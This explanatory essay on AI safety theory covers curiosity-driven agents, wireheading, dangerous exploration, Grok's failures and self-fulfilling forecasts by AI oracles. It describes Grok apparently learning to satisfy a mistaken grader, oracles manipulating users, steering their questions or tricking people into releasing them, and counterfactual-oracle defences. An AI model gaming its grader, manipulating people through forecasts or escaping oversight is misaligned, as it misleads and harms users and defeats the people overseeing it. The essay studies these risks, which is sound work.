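| Pull the lever when bell and door are equally likely | 1 | 1 |
| Pull the same lever again | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the lever when 99 per cent sure of the bell | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Pull a faulty lever that gives the wrong result one time in ten | 1 | 0.53 |
| Toss a coin that the agent knows to be fair | 1 | 0 |
| Roll a die that the agent knows to be fair | 2.58 | 0 |

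Expected surprise is the expected information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was right. The faulty lever has some of each. In a world without randomness, expected surprise equals expected information gain, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of agent have strong guarantees of good performance in all deterministic computable worlds.

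The entropy-seeking agent goes wrong when its environment contains randomness. Every roll of the die gives it 2.58 bits of surprise, however many times it has rolled before, so it has no reason to pull the lever. Orseau told Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent could become addicted to noise and watch a detuned television forever.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, shows this happening in a small simulation. Three agents started on a grid square next to a source of random signals. The source had so many possible signals that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring. The two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise. The information-seeking agent ignored it, because watching would not change its beliefs about the world.

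Designers following Musk's proposal could therefore get curiosity badly wrong while using a definition that looks reasonable. Alexander suspected that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something boring would score higher than people. He was right about the entropy-seeking agent, but the information-seeking agent at least doesn't seek out noise in the way he described.

### Agents that can fake their own inputs

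In 2011, Mark Ring and Orseau asked what advanced agents would do if they could control their own inputs. According to Muehlhauser's summary, some kinds of agent would take over their input and give themselves maximum reward, but a knowledge-seeking agent would not. Researchers now call this kind of self-reward in AI "wireheading". It resembles the behaviour of rats in a 1954 experiment that let them stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains.

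Orseau's explanation is that an agent can easily fake rewards but not knowledge. An agent that holds a card in front of its own camera learns nothing new, because it already knows what is on the card. He admitted that the 2011 agent's addiction to noise could count as a kind of self-delusion, which is another reason to prefer the later version.

He also distinguished seeking knowledge from trying to predict the future perfectly. An agent that aimed only to predict perfectly might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, because its predictions would then always be correct. A knowledge-seeking agent would see no value in this. It would also gain little by sabotaging a ferry, as the forecasting agent did, because it would learn very little from a ferry that never leaves port.

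"Truth-seeking" can mean aiming to be accurate or aiming to learn. An agent that aims to be accurate has a reason to make the world less varied, whereas one that aims to learn has a reason to keep it varied, at least until it has learned what it can. In this respect, curiosity seems a safer goal than accuracy for a planning agent, which counts in favour of Musk's emphasis on curiosity.

Orseau himself raised a caveat about the proofs. The standard theory treats the agent's mind as something outside the world it studies, but a real AI is a program on a computer, and people or accidents can alter its code and memory. He and Ring found that an agent would generally have difficulty noticing changes to its memory. A proof that an idealised agent won't deceive itself therefore may not apply to a machine whose records somebody can edit.

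### Would a knowledge-seeking agent protect people?

Musk's best reply would draw on the 2013 agent. Orseau and colleagues showed that this agent does not treat noise as information, so it would not replace people with static. It avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, so it has no reason to empty the solar system for the sake of certainty. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, so it may not need to carry out every gruesome experiment. If people are the richest source of information within reach, a patient agent would lose a lot of information by destroying them.

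Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent can learn 0.01 bits a day by watching a village, or five bits at once by running an experiment that kills everyone in it. If the agent plans one year ahead, it runs the experiment, because watching would yield only 3.65 bits. If it plans two years ahead, it keeps watching, because that would yield 7.3 bits. Planning further ahead therefore helps protect the villagers, as long as watching them continues to yield information.

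The agent can't keep learning from the village forever. If it began with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the village, its uncertainty was ten bits, and it can't expect to gain more than that in total. At 0.01 bits a day, it would finish in less than three years. Cohen and colleagues explain that the same is true of a whole world, because an agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn. Alexander's scientists lost interest in their happy rats for the same reason. An agent that has learned what it can from people has no epistemic reason to harm them, but it also has no epistemic reason to spare them if it could use the land and materials to study something else.

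The information argument also gives an agent a much stronger reason to preserve humanity than to spare any particular person. An agent that kept most of the world's population alive as a source of data could still dissect a few thousand people and lose almost none of that data.

Many informative experiments would do terrible harm without using up the source of information. For example, an agent might want to know whether the people of a town would evacuate calmly if the dam above them burst. It thinks calm and panic are equally likely, and the dam has a one in a thousand chance of bursting in any year. The agent can expect to gain 0.001 bits from a year of waiting, but it would gain one bit, a thousand times as much, immediately by breaking the dam.

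A human scientist would not break the dam, because she also cares about the people below it, but the formula for information gain has no term for them. The agent may find a harmless way to answer the question, such as a survey or a simulation, and would use it if it gave as much information in less time. But although the agent has been proved to learn to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, the proof doesn't guarantee that it will learn this from harmless evidence.

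A knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps, which are situations from which it could learn nothing more. This makes it less safe than one might hope, because human extinction would not be a trap for an agent that still had the rest of the universe to explore.

### Why thorough exploration leads to irreversible harm

Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result about the danger of exploring. Most research on learning from rewards assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake because it can always return to where it was. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption and asked what happens to agents that explore thoroughly.

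Their results concern agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In the strong form, the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, in any computable world. This standard is modest, since an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nothing it could do would get it out. The theorems cover agents that pursue rewards, not pure knowledge-seekers, though two of the covered designs explore by the same method as Orseau's agent.

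The proof begins by showing that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it has pulled a lever a thousand times without benefit and decides never to pull it again. Everything it has observed is consistent with a computable world in which the next pull brings the maximum reward for ever. In that world, giving up on the lever would leave the agent permanently worse off than it could be, so an agent with the guarantee can't give up. The same reasoning applies to any plan that a computer program could describe, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up, so the agent must carry out each such plan infinitely often.

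Suppose one of those plans has a small chance of causing a disaster each time the agent tries it. If the chance is one in a thousand, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster over a thousand attempts, and about a one in 22,000 chance over ten thousand. Since the attempts never stop, the probability that it avoids disaster for ever is zero. The only other possibility is that the disaster becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that nothing the agent does could still cause it.

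Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the real world has a value that approaches the maximum, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Under this assumption, they conclude that the agent will eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it has lost the ability to bring about its own destruction. They chose the word because people and other capable agents in the real world can normally destroy themselves, and an agent that lost this ability would lose many others with it.

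The theorem applies to any event definable by the agent's actions and observations, including a meltdown at a reactor it controls. The agent either causes the meltdown or reaches a point where it no longer can. The second outcome might be a good one, such as the staff locking it out of the control room, but then people are safe because of the lock, not because of the agent's curiosity.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question, since he would have had to jump to be sure of learning everything.

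AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser, can behave more like that child. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing at first but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. At the start, it is worth trying the uncertain action once, because this raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the action will never give a reward has risen to 102/103, and the expected gain from another attempt is smaller than the reward AIXI would give up. AIXI may therefore stop exploring for good. A pure knowledge-seeker gives up no reward when it explores, so it lacks this restraint.

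Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. The more information Mentee expects to gain from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability it hands over control goes to zero. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes, it did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. This looks like a good way to explore, but its safety comes from the mentor, who knows or cares about dangers that Mentee has not yet learned to avoid.

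### Lies, contradictions and HAL

Musk's warning about forced falsehoods does not depend on curiosity. He repeated it on 10 October 2026 at an event for Tesla owners in Texas, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said truth should be the first principle to instil in a superintelligence, and that an AI that must obey two contradictory principles will reach impossible conclusions or get stuck.

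Musk's prediction of madness seems to rest mostly on a film. It has some basis in classical logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that proved theorems from contradictory premises could prove anything. But language models do not work by deriving theorems from a list of premises, and people often hold contradictory beliefs without going mad.

A better reason for his advice is the "strategic delusion" that Evans and colleagues described, in which training pushes a system to believe whatever it is convenient to say. An AI with false beliefs about drug doses could hurt people without any bad motive. Training a system to hide its beliefs also makes it harder to check what it is doing. Developers have good reason to avoid both delusion and concealment, whether or not contradictions lead to breakdowns.

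HAL is a poor example of the danger Musk has in mind. In Musk's version of the story, HAL's orders to deliver the astronauts and to keep secrets from them did not contradict each other, because HAL could obey both by delivering the astronauts dead. It killed the crew because it reasoned correctly. Permission to tell them the truth would have removed this motive, so the story supports the advice not to order an AI to deceive people. But HAL had no reason of its own to keep the crew alive, and a later order might have given it another motive to kill them.

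The example of the paperclip-making superintelligence also counts against the claim that true and consistent beliefs make an AI safe. Consistent beliefs can be false, and true beliefs are useful for harmful purposes as well as good ones. To make its paperclips, the superintelligence needs accurate and consistent beliefs about steel, factories and the people who might switch it off. The claim that understanding people would also lead an AI to care about them needs a separate argument.

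### The record of Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, shows how far a product can be from the aim that its founder announces. In May 2025 it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on Musk's social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions, including ones that told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and to keep its replies engaging.

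These failures are weak evidence about what a truth-seeking AI would do because, according to xAI, the instructions pushed Grok towards other things. They are better evidence that truth-seeking did not control Grok's behaviour, since a few lines about tone were enough to override it.

Masnick and Bode of the technology blog Techdirt report that, around the end of 2025, Grok was producing images of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down, without their consent. Musk at first joined in by asking for such a picture with his own head on it, and later said that people who misused Grok in this way would face consequences. Police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and a number of people sued the company. An AI can produce images like these without making a factual mistake, so training Grok to be more accurate would not have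 taught it to refuse.

According to 凤凰网, Musk said at the Tesla event in October 2026 that he had been reading records of the reinforcement learning for a new version of Grok. In this process, a grading program marks the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned good marks. He said some questions were ambiguous or had no right answer. In other cases Grok answered correctly, but the grader marked it wrong because the answer key was mistaken. The model then searched for another answer that would pass.

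Suppose the answer key used in training is wrong on five questions in every hundred. A model that always gives the true answer scores 95, but one that has learned to predict the key's mistakes scores 100, so training will favour the second model. That model may know the right answers and have learned not to give them. Training rewards the grader's verdict, which matches the truth only when the grader is right. Engineers can correct mistakes they notice in the key, but they have no better key for questions that nobody knows how to answer.

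Musk, however, said that the model's written reasoning read like that of someone answering with a gun to his head, and he worried that a superintelligence might one day take revenge for such treatment. The records are good evidence of what the grader rewarded but much weaker evidence that Grok felt anything, since a model that learned from human writing can produce desperate-sounding text without being desperate.

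By the end of 2026, Musk wanted AI to value more than truth and curiosity. In a podcast for the American magazine Tablet on 1 December, excerpted in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that people should defend advancement by merit and freedom of action, thought and speech, and find a way to instil these values in AI. He also praised an idea he had heard years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, that AI should maximise humanity's collective freedom of action, as long as people do not harm one another. An AI with that goal would care how people live, so it would no longer aim only at knowledge. Its designers would also have to decide what counts as freedom and harm, and so would face the question Musk had raised in 2023 about whose morality to use.

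## Forecasts that make themselves true

A curious AI might harm people by experimenting on them, but an AI that only makes forecasts can also change people's lives, because they read its forecasts and act on them. If a forecast changes the chance of the event it describes, several different forecasts may each be correct if the AI gives them, and aiming for accuracy may give it no reason to choose one over another.

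*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Suppose that announcing a 0.1 chance of success makes the chance 0.1, announcing 0.8 makes it 0.8, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. The oracle's forecast would then be accurate whichever of these figures it announced.

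The expected Brier loss of an honest forecast, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.09 for an answer of 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.16 for 0.8. Minimising this loss rules out 0.8 but doesn't favour 0.9 over 0.1. The choice matters to the founder, because her company will probably fail if the oracle answers 0.1 and probably succeed if it answers 0.9. Something other than accuracy has to break the tie, perhaps the order in which the program tries out answers or a preference that training gave it by accident. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this freedom to bring about outcomes it prefers.

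A small change in the numbers would break the tie. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when several forecasts of a yes-or-no event would all be correct, the one with the best score is always either the lowest or the highest. Regardless of the founder's interests, the oracle would choose failure if the lowest figure in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.1, and success if the highest were 0.95 instead of 0.9.

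### Reaction functions

A *reaction function* *f* gives the probability *f*(*q*) that an event would have if a forecast of *q* were announced. A forecast is *self-consistent* when *f*(*q*) = *q*, meaning it is still correct after people have read it and reacted. Mathematicians call such a *q* a fixed point of *f*.

Heitzig supposes a chance of success for the start-up under each possible forecast. The chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, but announcing 0.4 would unsettle the investors and lower it to 0.31. Correcting the forecast to 0.31 would lower the chance to 0.23, and further corrections would take it to 0.17, then 0.14, and finally 0.1, where the forecast and the chance agree. The oracle would lower the company's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1 even though each correction was honest.

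Repeated correction takes any starting figure below 0.8 to 0.1 and any figure above 0.8 to 0.9. A forecast of exactly 0.8 is correct but unstable. Near 0.8, announcing a figure one percentage point too low lowers the real chance by about 1.17 points, so correcting the forecast moves it further from 0.8. Near 0.1, the same error lowers the real chance by only about half a point, so the corrections shrink and the forecast settles at 0.1. An oracle that keeps correcting itself has no preference about the company, but its starting figure can still determine what happens to the company.

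### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

Social scientists argued about this long before AI forecasters existed. The economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would react to them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy, and the philosopher Karl Popper later used the term "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on the event it predicts.

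In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, answered the claim that a public forecast can't be correct if people react to it. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a correct forecast can exist. The proof is easy to picture for a single probability. The real chance can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So if the real chance changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point.

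The proof fails if the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose a city closes an unsafe bridge whenever the forecast chance of an accident is 5 per cent or more. No public forecast would be correct, because the city would close the bridge after a forecast of 5 per cent or more, making the chance zero, and keep it open after a lower forecast, when the chance would be 8 per cent.

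The theorem also doesn't limit the number of correct forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be correct if published. Heitzig argues that having several correct answers is the difficulty for AI oracles, because choosing among them is an act.

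Self-fulfilling forecasts are common outside economics. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject. In one of its examples, a bank's model rates a borrower as a high risk, so the bank charges more interest, which pushes the borrower into default. In another, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. In both cases, the model then looks accurate in the records.

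Other forecasts make the predicted event less likely. If a hospital's model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. A job centre may offer training to people its model predicts will stay unemployed, which helps them find work. When a higher forecast always makes the event less likely, and does so smoothly, there is exactly one self-consistent answer, so the oracle has no others to choose from. Several answers can be correct only if a higher forecast makes the event more likely over at least part of the range.

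Forecasts in financial markets could either fulfil or negate themselves. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, asks how likely a recognised oracle with great influence on the market is to make predictions that negate themselves. A forecast that shares will fall next month may cause the fall by frightening investors. It may instead make the shares fall today, so that they don't fall any further next month.

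A trial on a few users may not reveal which way people will react. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that developers retrain on one group and then release to a wider population. It finds that in the worst case, the small group makes the model's predictions come true while the population makes them false. For instance, drivers who test a navigation app in San Francisco could make it look more reliable than it will be across the Bay Area.

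### Two ways to judge a forecast that changes the world

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the subject to machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. Their framework distinguishes two standards that coincide when forecasts don't affect what they predict.

A forecast is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would have had a better expected score, allowing for each forecast's effect on the outcome. It is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would have had a better expected score with the probability held fixed at the value the original forecast produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only a forecast equal to that probability has the best expected score, so the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

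Engineers who repeatedly fit a model to the latest data, deploy it and collect new data are in effect looking for stability. In each round, they treat the data as given. An agent that works out in advance how people will react to every possible report, and then picks the report with the best score, is looking for optimality, and the report it picks may be false.

### When a false forecast scores best

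Suppose a petrol station has a 0.1 chance of running dry this week if the forecast is zero. Higher forecasts lead more drivers to fill their tanks early, so reporting *q* makes the chance 0.1 + 0.5*q*. The only self-consistent report is 0.2, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

If the forecaster instead reports zero, the true chance is 0.1. The loss is 1 if the station runs dry and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected loss is only 0.10. For any report the expected loss is

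(0.1 + 0.5*q*)(1 − *q*)² + (0.9 − 0.5*q*)*q*² = 0.1 + 0.3*q*

This rises steadily with *q*, so the best report is zero. The forecaster loses 0.01 because its report differs from the truth, but saves 0.07 because the event has become easier to predict.

In this example the lie helps drivers, because it halves the chance of a shortage. If the same reaction function described a charity appeal, and the event were the appeal reaching its target, the lie would again score best, but it would halve the appeal's chance of success.

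False reports also do best for Heitzig's start-up. His formula gives these results:

| Announced chance of success | Real chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The oracle would do better by announcing certain failure or certain success than by giving any of the correct answers. Again, it has no reason to prefer success to failure.

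Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such cases are normal. For every strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction functions have only one self-consistent forecast, and that forecast does not have the best score. Under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, the probability that any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has the best score is zero.

In the petrol station example, if the forecaster reports 0.19 instead of 0.2, the true chance becomes 0.195. The gap of 0.005 adds only 0.000025 to the expected penalty, because the Brier score squares it, while the fall in uncertainty lowers the penalty by about 0.003, more than a hundred times as much. Under any proper scoring rule, a small lie adds so little to the penalty that even a small influence on the event can outweigh it. This doesn't happen when a small change in the report leaves the uncertainty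 unchanged, for instance because nobody reacts to it or because the Brier forecast is exactly 0.5.

The gap between the best-scoring report and the truth depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, when the real chance changes in proportion to the forecast, this gap can be as large as half the slope of the reaction function, for slopes up to 0.5. For example, if each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the real chance, the report can be off by 10 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated cases with five possible outcomes. Across 948 randomly chosen reaction functions, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps.

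For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report as close to the truth as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously, so one might have to offer a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

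These results apply to a forecaster that knows how its report will change the event and chooses the report to get the best score, not to a program that fits fixed records or one that takes the current probability as given each time it updates. The simulations use very simple reaction functions, so they are better evidence that large errors are possible than that real oracles would make errors that large.

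### A person who can make her own beliefs true

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a similar problem for people. *Accuracy-first epistemology* is the view that accuracy is the fundamental good of belief and that other rules of rational belief exist because they help achieve it. Greaves asked what this view recommends to someone whose beliefs change the facts.

In the case called *Promotion*, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers staff without much confidence. If Alice believes to degree *x* that he will promote her, the chance that he does is 1 − *x*. Only a belief of 0.5 matches the chance it produces. In *Leap*, Bob wants to jump over a chasm, and confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his degree of belief that he will succeed. Every belief he could adopt therefore matches the chance it produces, and his expected loss is *x*(1 − *x*). He can reduce this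 to zero by becoming certain either that he will clear the chasm or that he will fall into it.

The hardest case is *Imps*. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5*x*, where *x* is her degree of belief that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her expected loss is 0.25 for each of them, or 2.5 in total. If she persuades herself that there is no child in front of her, that false belief gives her a loss of 1, but she can predict perfectly that all ten will come out, so her total loss is only 1.

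Greaves concluded that accuracy-first epistemology would approve of taking this "epistemic bribe", although doing so seems plainly irrational. Konek and Levinstein (2017) defended the view in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* by separating a state of belief from the act of adopting it. They borrowed an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes down butter when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes.

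Beliefs are like the detective's notes, which are good if they fit the world. If she sneaked butter into the man's basket to make her notes correct, she would not be a better observer. Konek and Levinstein argue that rational belief depends only on fit, so Emily should believe that the child is there. If she takes the bribe, she can tell that different beliefs would fit her present situation better than her own.

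This seems a good account of what it is rational to believe, but it does little to show that an agent whose terminal goal is accuracy would be safe. Konek and Levinstein accept that if Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is the best *act* available to her, and an agent with that goal chooses acts. Their reply also gives Bob no way to decide whether to expect to land safely, because each of his possible beliefs fits the chance it creates.

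Carr (2019) argues that accuracy-first defences of some standard rules of belief, including the rule for updating on evidence, succeed only if one does not judge beliefs by their consequences. A designer who wants an AI to pursue accuracy therefore has to specify whether it should only fit its beliefs to the world or should also change the world whenever that would make its beliefs more accurate.

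### Predict-O-Matic

An AI might make self-fulfilling forecasts even if nobody gave it accuracy as a goal. In a 2019 story by Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, a company trains a machine called Predict-O-Matic to reduce its prediction error, and the characters discuss whether it will begin to manipulate people. An engineer explains that the machine does not treat its answer as separate from what it expects to observe, so an answer that makes itself true is as good as any other correct answer.

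John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine would probably not do this by default. While it is working out an answer, it can't know what the answer will be. Its picture of the world may include a box on a desk that makes predictions, but it need not recognize that box as itself, just as people don't know how brains work merely because they have them. Maxwell thought that programmers would have to add special code to give the machine a sense of itself.

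A participant in the discussion answered that training could produce this without special code. Like the traffic program whose engineers keep the best versions every night, a machine whose score depends on events it has influenced would drift towards self-consistent answers. The participant agreed that this probably wouldn't happen to a model trained on data it cannot affect and then frozen.

Demski added that the machine can arrive at self-fulfilling answers without searching for them. Suppose a man keeps asking it what he will do next and tends to follow its predictions. This makes his behavior slightly more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, he follows it more closely, and over time his behavior narrows to the habits that work best as predictions. The result is a self-consistent forecast that neither the machine nor the man was searching for.

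The machine doesn't need self-knowledge to make self-fulfilling predictions, either. In Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, the machine has only a vague idea that predictions from the box on the desk always seem to come true. To predict an event, it may first guess what the box will predict and then give the same answer. When people's reactions make the prediction come true, the machine has more evidence for that idea.

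A commenter took this further by supposing that the machine believes the box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Somebody asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A pessimistic answer would make people neglect their digital records and buy paper and paperclips instead, so the machine expects the box to give that answer and gives it too. The answer comes true. Making paperclips isn't the machine's goal, but its mistaken belief about the box has become correct because the machine held it.

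The example is ingenious, but it does not explain why a machine would come to hold such an odd belief. Demski's example of the man whose habits narrow is more worrying because it requires only a predictor that keeps learning from people who follow its advice. A frozen model lacks this feedback. A very capable one might still deduce that self-fulfilling answers exist, but that knowledge alone would not give it a reason to choose one.

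### How far from normal can a self-confirming forecast be?

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that a self-consistent forecast can be arbitrarily far from what would have happened without any forecast. In his example, a rich donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks it to predict the final amount. The donor will then give £1 less than the charity predicts, so the only correct prediction is zero, and the charity receives nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000.

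A prediction of £1,000,000 would have been wrong by only £1 in either case. To remove that error, the forecaster has to move the donation by a million pounds. The original cheque does not affect the result, which depends entirely on how the donor reacts to predictions. Armstrong adds that asking for less precision does not reliably help, because one can design a donor whose reactions are most predictable at any chosen amount.

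Armstrong admits that real donors don't behave like this. People usually have reasons for what they give, and a forecast influences them only slightly. He is more concerned about forecasts that suggest a completely new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company with an annual profit of £100,000 asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If it answers zero, she may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the company, which would make the forecast correct. If it answers £10 million, she may search her projects for the one gamble that could earn that much and put all her money into it.

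His strangest example is a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits can be read as 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which spell "SUPERINT" if each number stands for a letter of the alphabet. The owner sees the hint and builds a superintelligence, which earns her exactly that profit. To make this forecast, the AI only needed to find a number that would come true if announced, and it did not need to want a superintelligence.

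The donor example applies to any forecaster whose forecasts must be correct after publication, including one that just keeps correcting its errors. The coded message requires much more, because the AI must understand people well enough to find an unusual answer that would work. Armstrong thinks a simple predictor of share prices would be unlikely to find one. But he fears an AI could develop this ability gradually, by learning which ordinary forecasts are best at making themselves true and getting better at influencing people in the process.

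### Steering users towards easier questions

Besides influencing the answer to the current question, the oracle may also gain by influencing which questions people ask next, as Bostrom and Gwern Branwen pointed out. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, finds the same incentive in an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error.

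Suppose a shipping company asks its oracle 100 questions a week. Half are about whether ships will leave on time tomorrow, with an average loss of 0.02, and half are about whether freight prices will rise next year, with an average loss of 0.20. If the staff replaced the price questions with more about departures, the oracle's total loss would fall by 50 × 0.18, or 9 points, a week, even though it had learned nothing.

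It could discourage them by giving terrible price forecasts for a week. If this raised its loss on those 50 questions to 0.50 each, it would add 15 points to its total loss, which the oracle would make up in less than two weeks. The company would lose the half of the service it probably needed most. An oracle that minimises its *total* error would do even better if people stopped asking it questions altogether.

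The argument requires an oracle that plans for its score on many future questions, or one produced by a process that repeatedly keeps the versions with the lowest error over long periods. Genewein and colleagues treat a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are the texts it writes. This is a broad use of "agent", since a model's texts can affect people even if the model didn't choose them for that purpose.

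An oracle that maximizes only its score on the current answer would not give up 15 points this week to save 9 a week later. It could still tell the founder that her company will fail, because the whole reward for that forecast comes from a single question.

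## Oracle designs that remove the reward for influence

An ordinary oracle can raise its score by influencing the founder's company, because her investors read the forecast before the outcome decides the score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes removing this incentive with a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

They assumed a worst case in which the oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would trick people into releasing it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position would give that answer.

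### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Suppose the founder puts her question to a counterfactual oracle. The oracle writes its answer where nobody can see it, and a random device then erases the answer with a probability of, say, one in a hundred. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read what it wrote. If the answer is erased, no person ever sees it, but an automatic system keeps a record and scores it with a proper scoring rule once the company has succeeded or failed.

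The oracle doesn't know in advance which will happen, but its reward is zero in every case where people read the answer. It can therefore do better only by improving its score in the erased cases. In those cases nobody has reacted to the answer, so the company's chance of success is 0.4 whatever the oracle wrote. For an answer of *q*, the expected Brier loss after an erasure is

(*q* − 0.4)² + 0.24

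which is lowest at *q* = 0.4. Under ordinary scoring, the oracle did best by announcing certain failure or certain success, each with an expected loss of 0.05. Those answers now cost 0.40 and 0.60.

The oracle also gets no reward for a message that persuades people to release it, because it has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time anybody reads the message. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a causal diagram. The answer can still affect the actual world, but the reward no longer depends on what happens there, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The argument assumes that the answer cannot corrupt the grading system.

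### What erasure costs

With one erasure in a hundred, the oracle must answer 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored examples. More frequent erasures would speed up its training but leave people without an answer more often. Grading also requires an outcome to compare with the erased answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and the device erases the answer, they have to test the treatment anyway, or the oracle learns nothing from the question.

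The design also requires that staff not ask a second oracle when they lose the first one's answer. Suppose the founder does this, the second oracle announces 0.4, and the investors' reaction lowers the company's chance to 0.31. If the first oracle expected this, its best answer was 0.31, although the founder wanted to know her chances with no forecast. Rubi and Johannes, in their forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think that in practice people would keep asking important questions, perhaps in different words. The training data would then come from a world where people had already seen the oracle's views on the subject, and the oracle's answers could gradually become self-fulfilling again.

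Other people's oracles cause the same problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that everybody will read the other's. The petrol station is a simpler example. A public forecast of *q* raises its chance of running dry from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.5*q*. A lone counterfactual oracle would answer 0.1. With two oracles, each forecast has to equal 0.1 plus half of the other, so both must be 0.2, which is the same self-consistent forecast that an ordinary oracle could have given.

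Designers might try to avoid this by asking the oracle about a world without oracles, but people in that world would want to build one, and a world where nobody could build one would be very different from ours. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to answer such questions either, since no erasure can turn the actual world into one without oracles.

Even when erasure works perfectly, the published answer describes what would have happened if nobody had read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the resulting error by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, each company earned between 0 and 25. With a published forecast, it earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast,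 the network learned to forecast 6, and publication then raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward the network for giving it.

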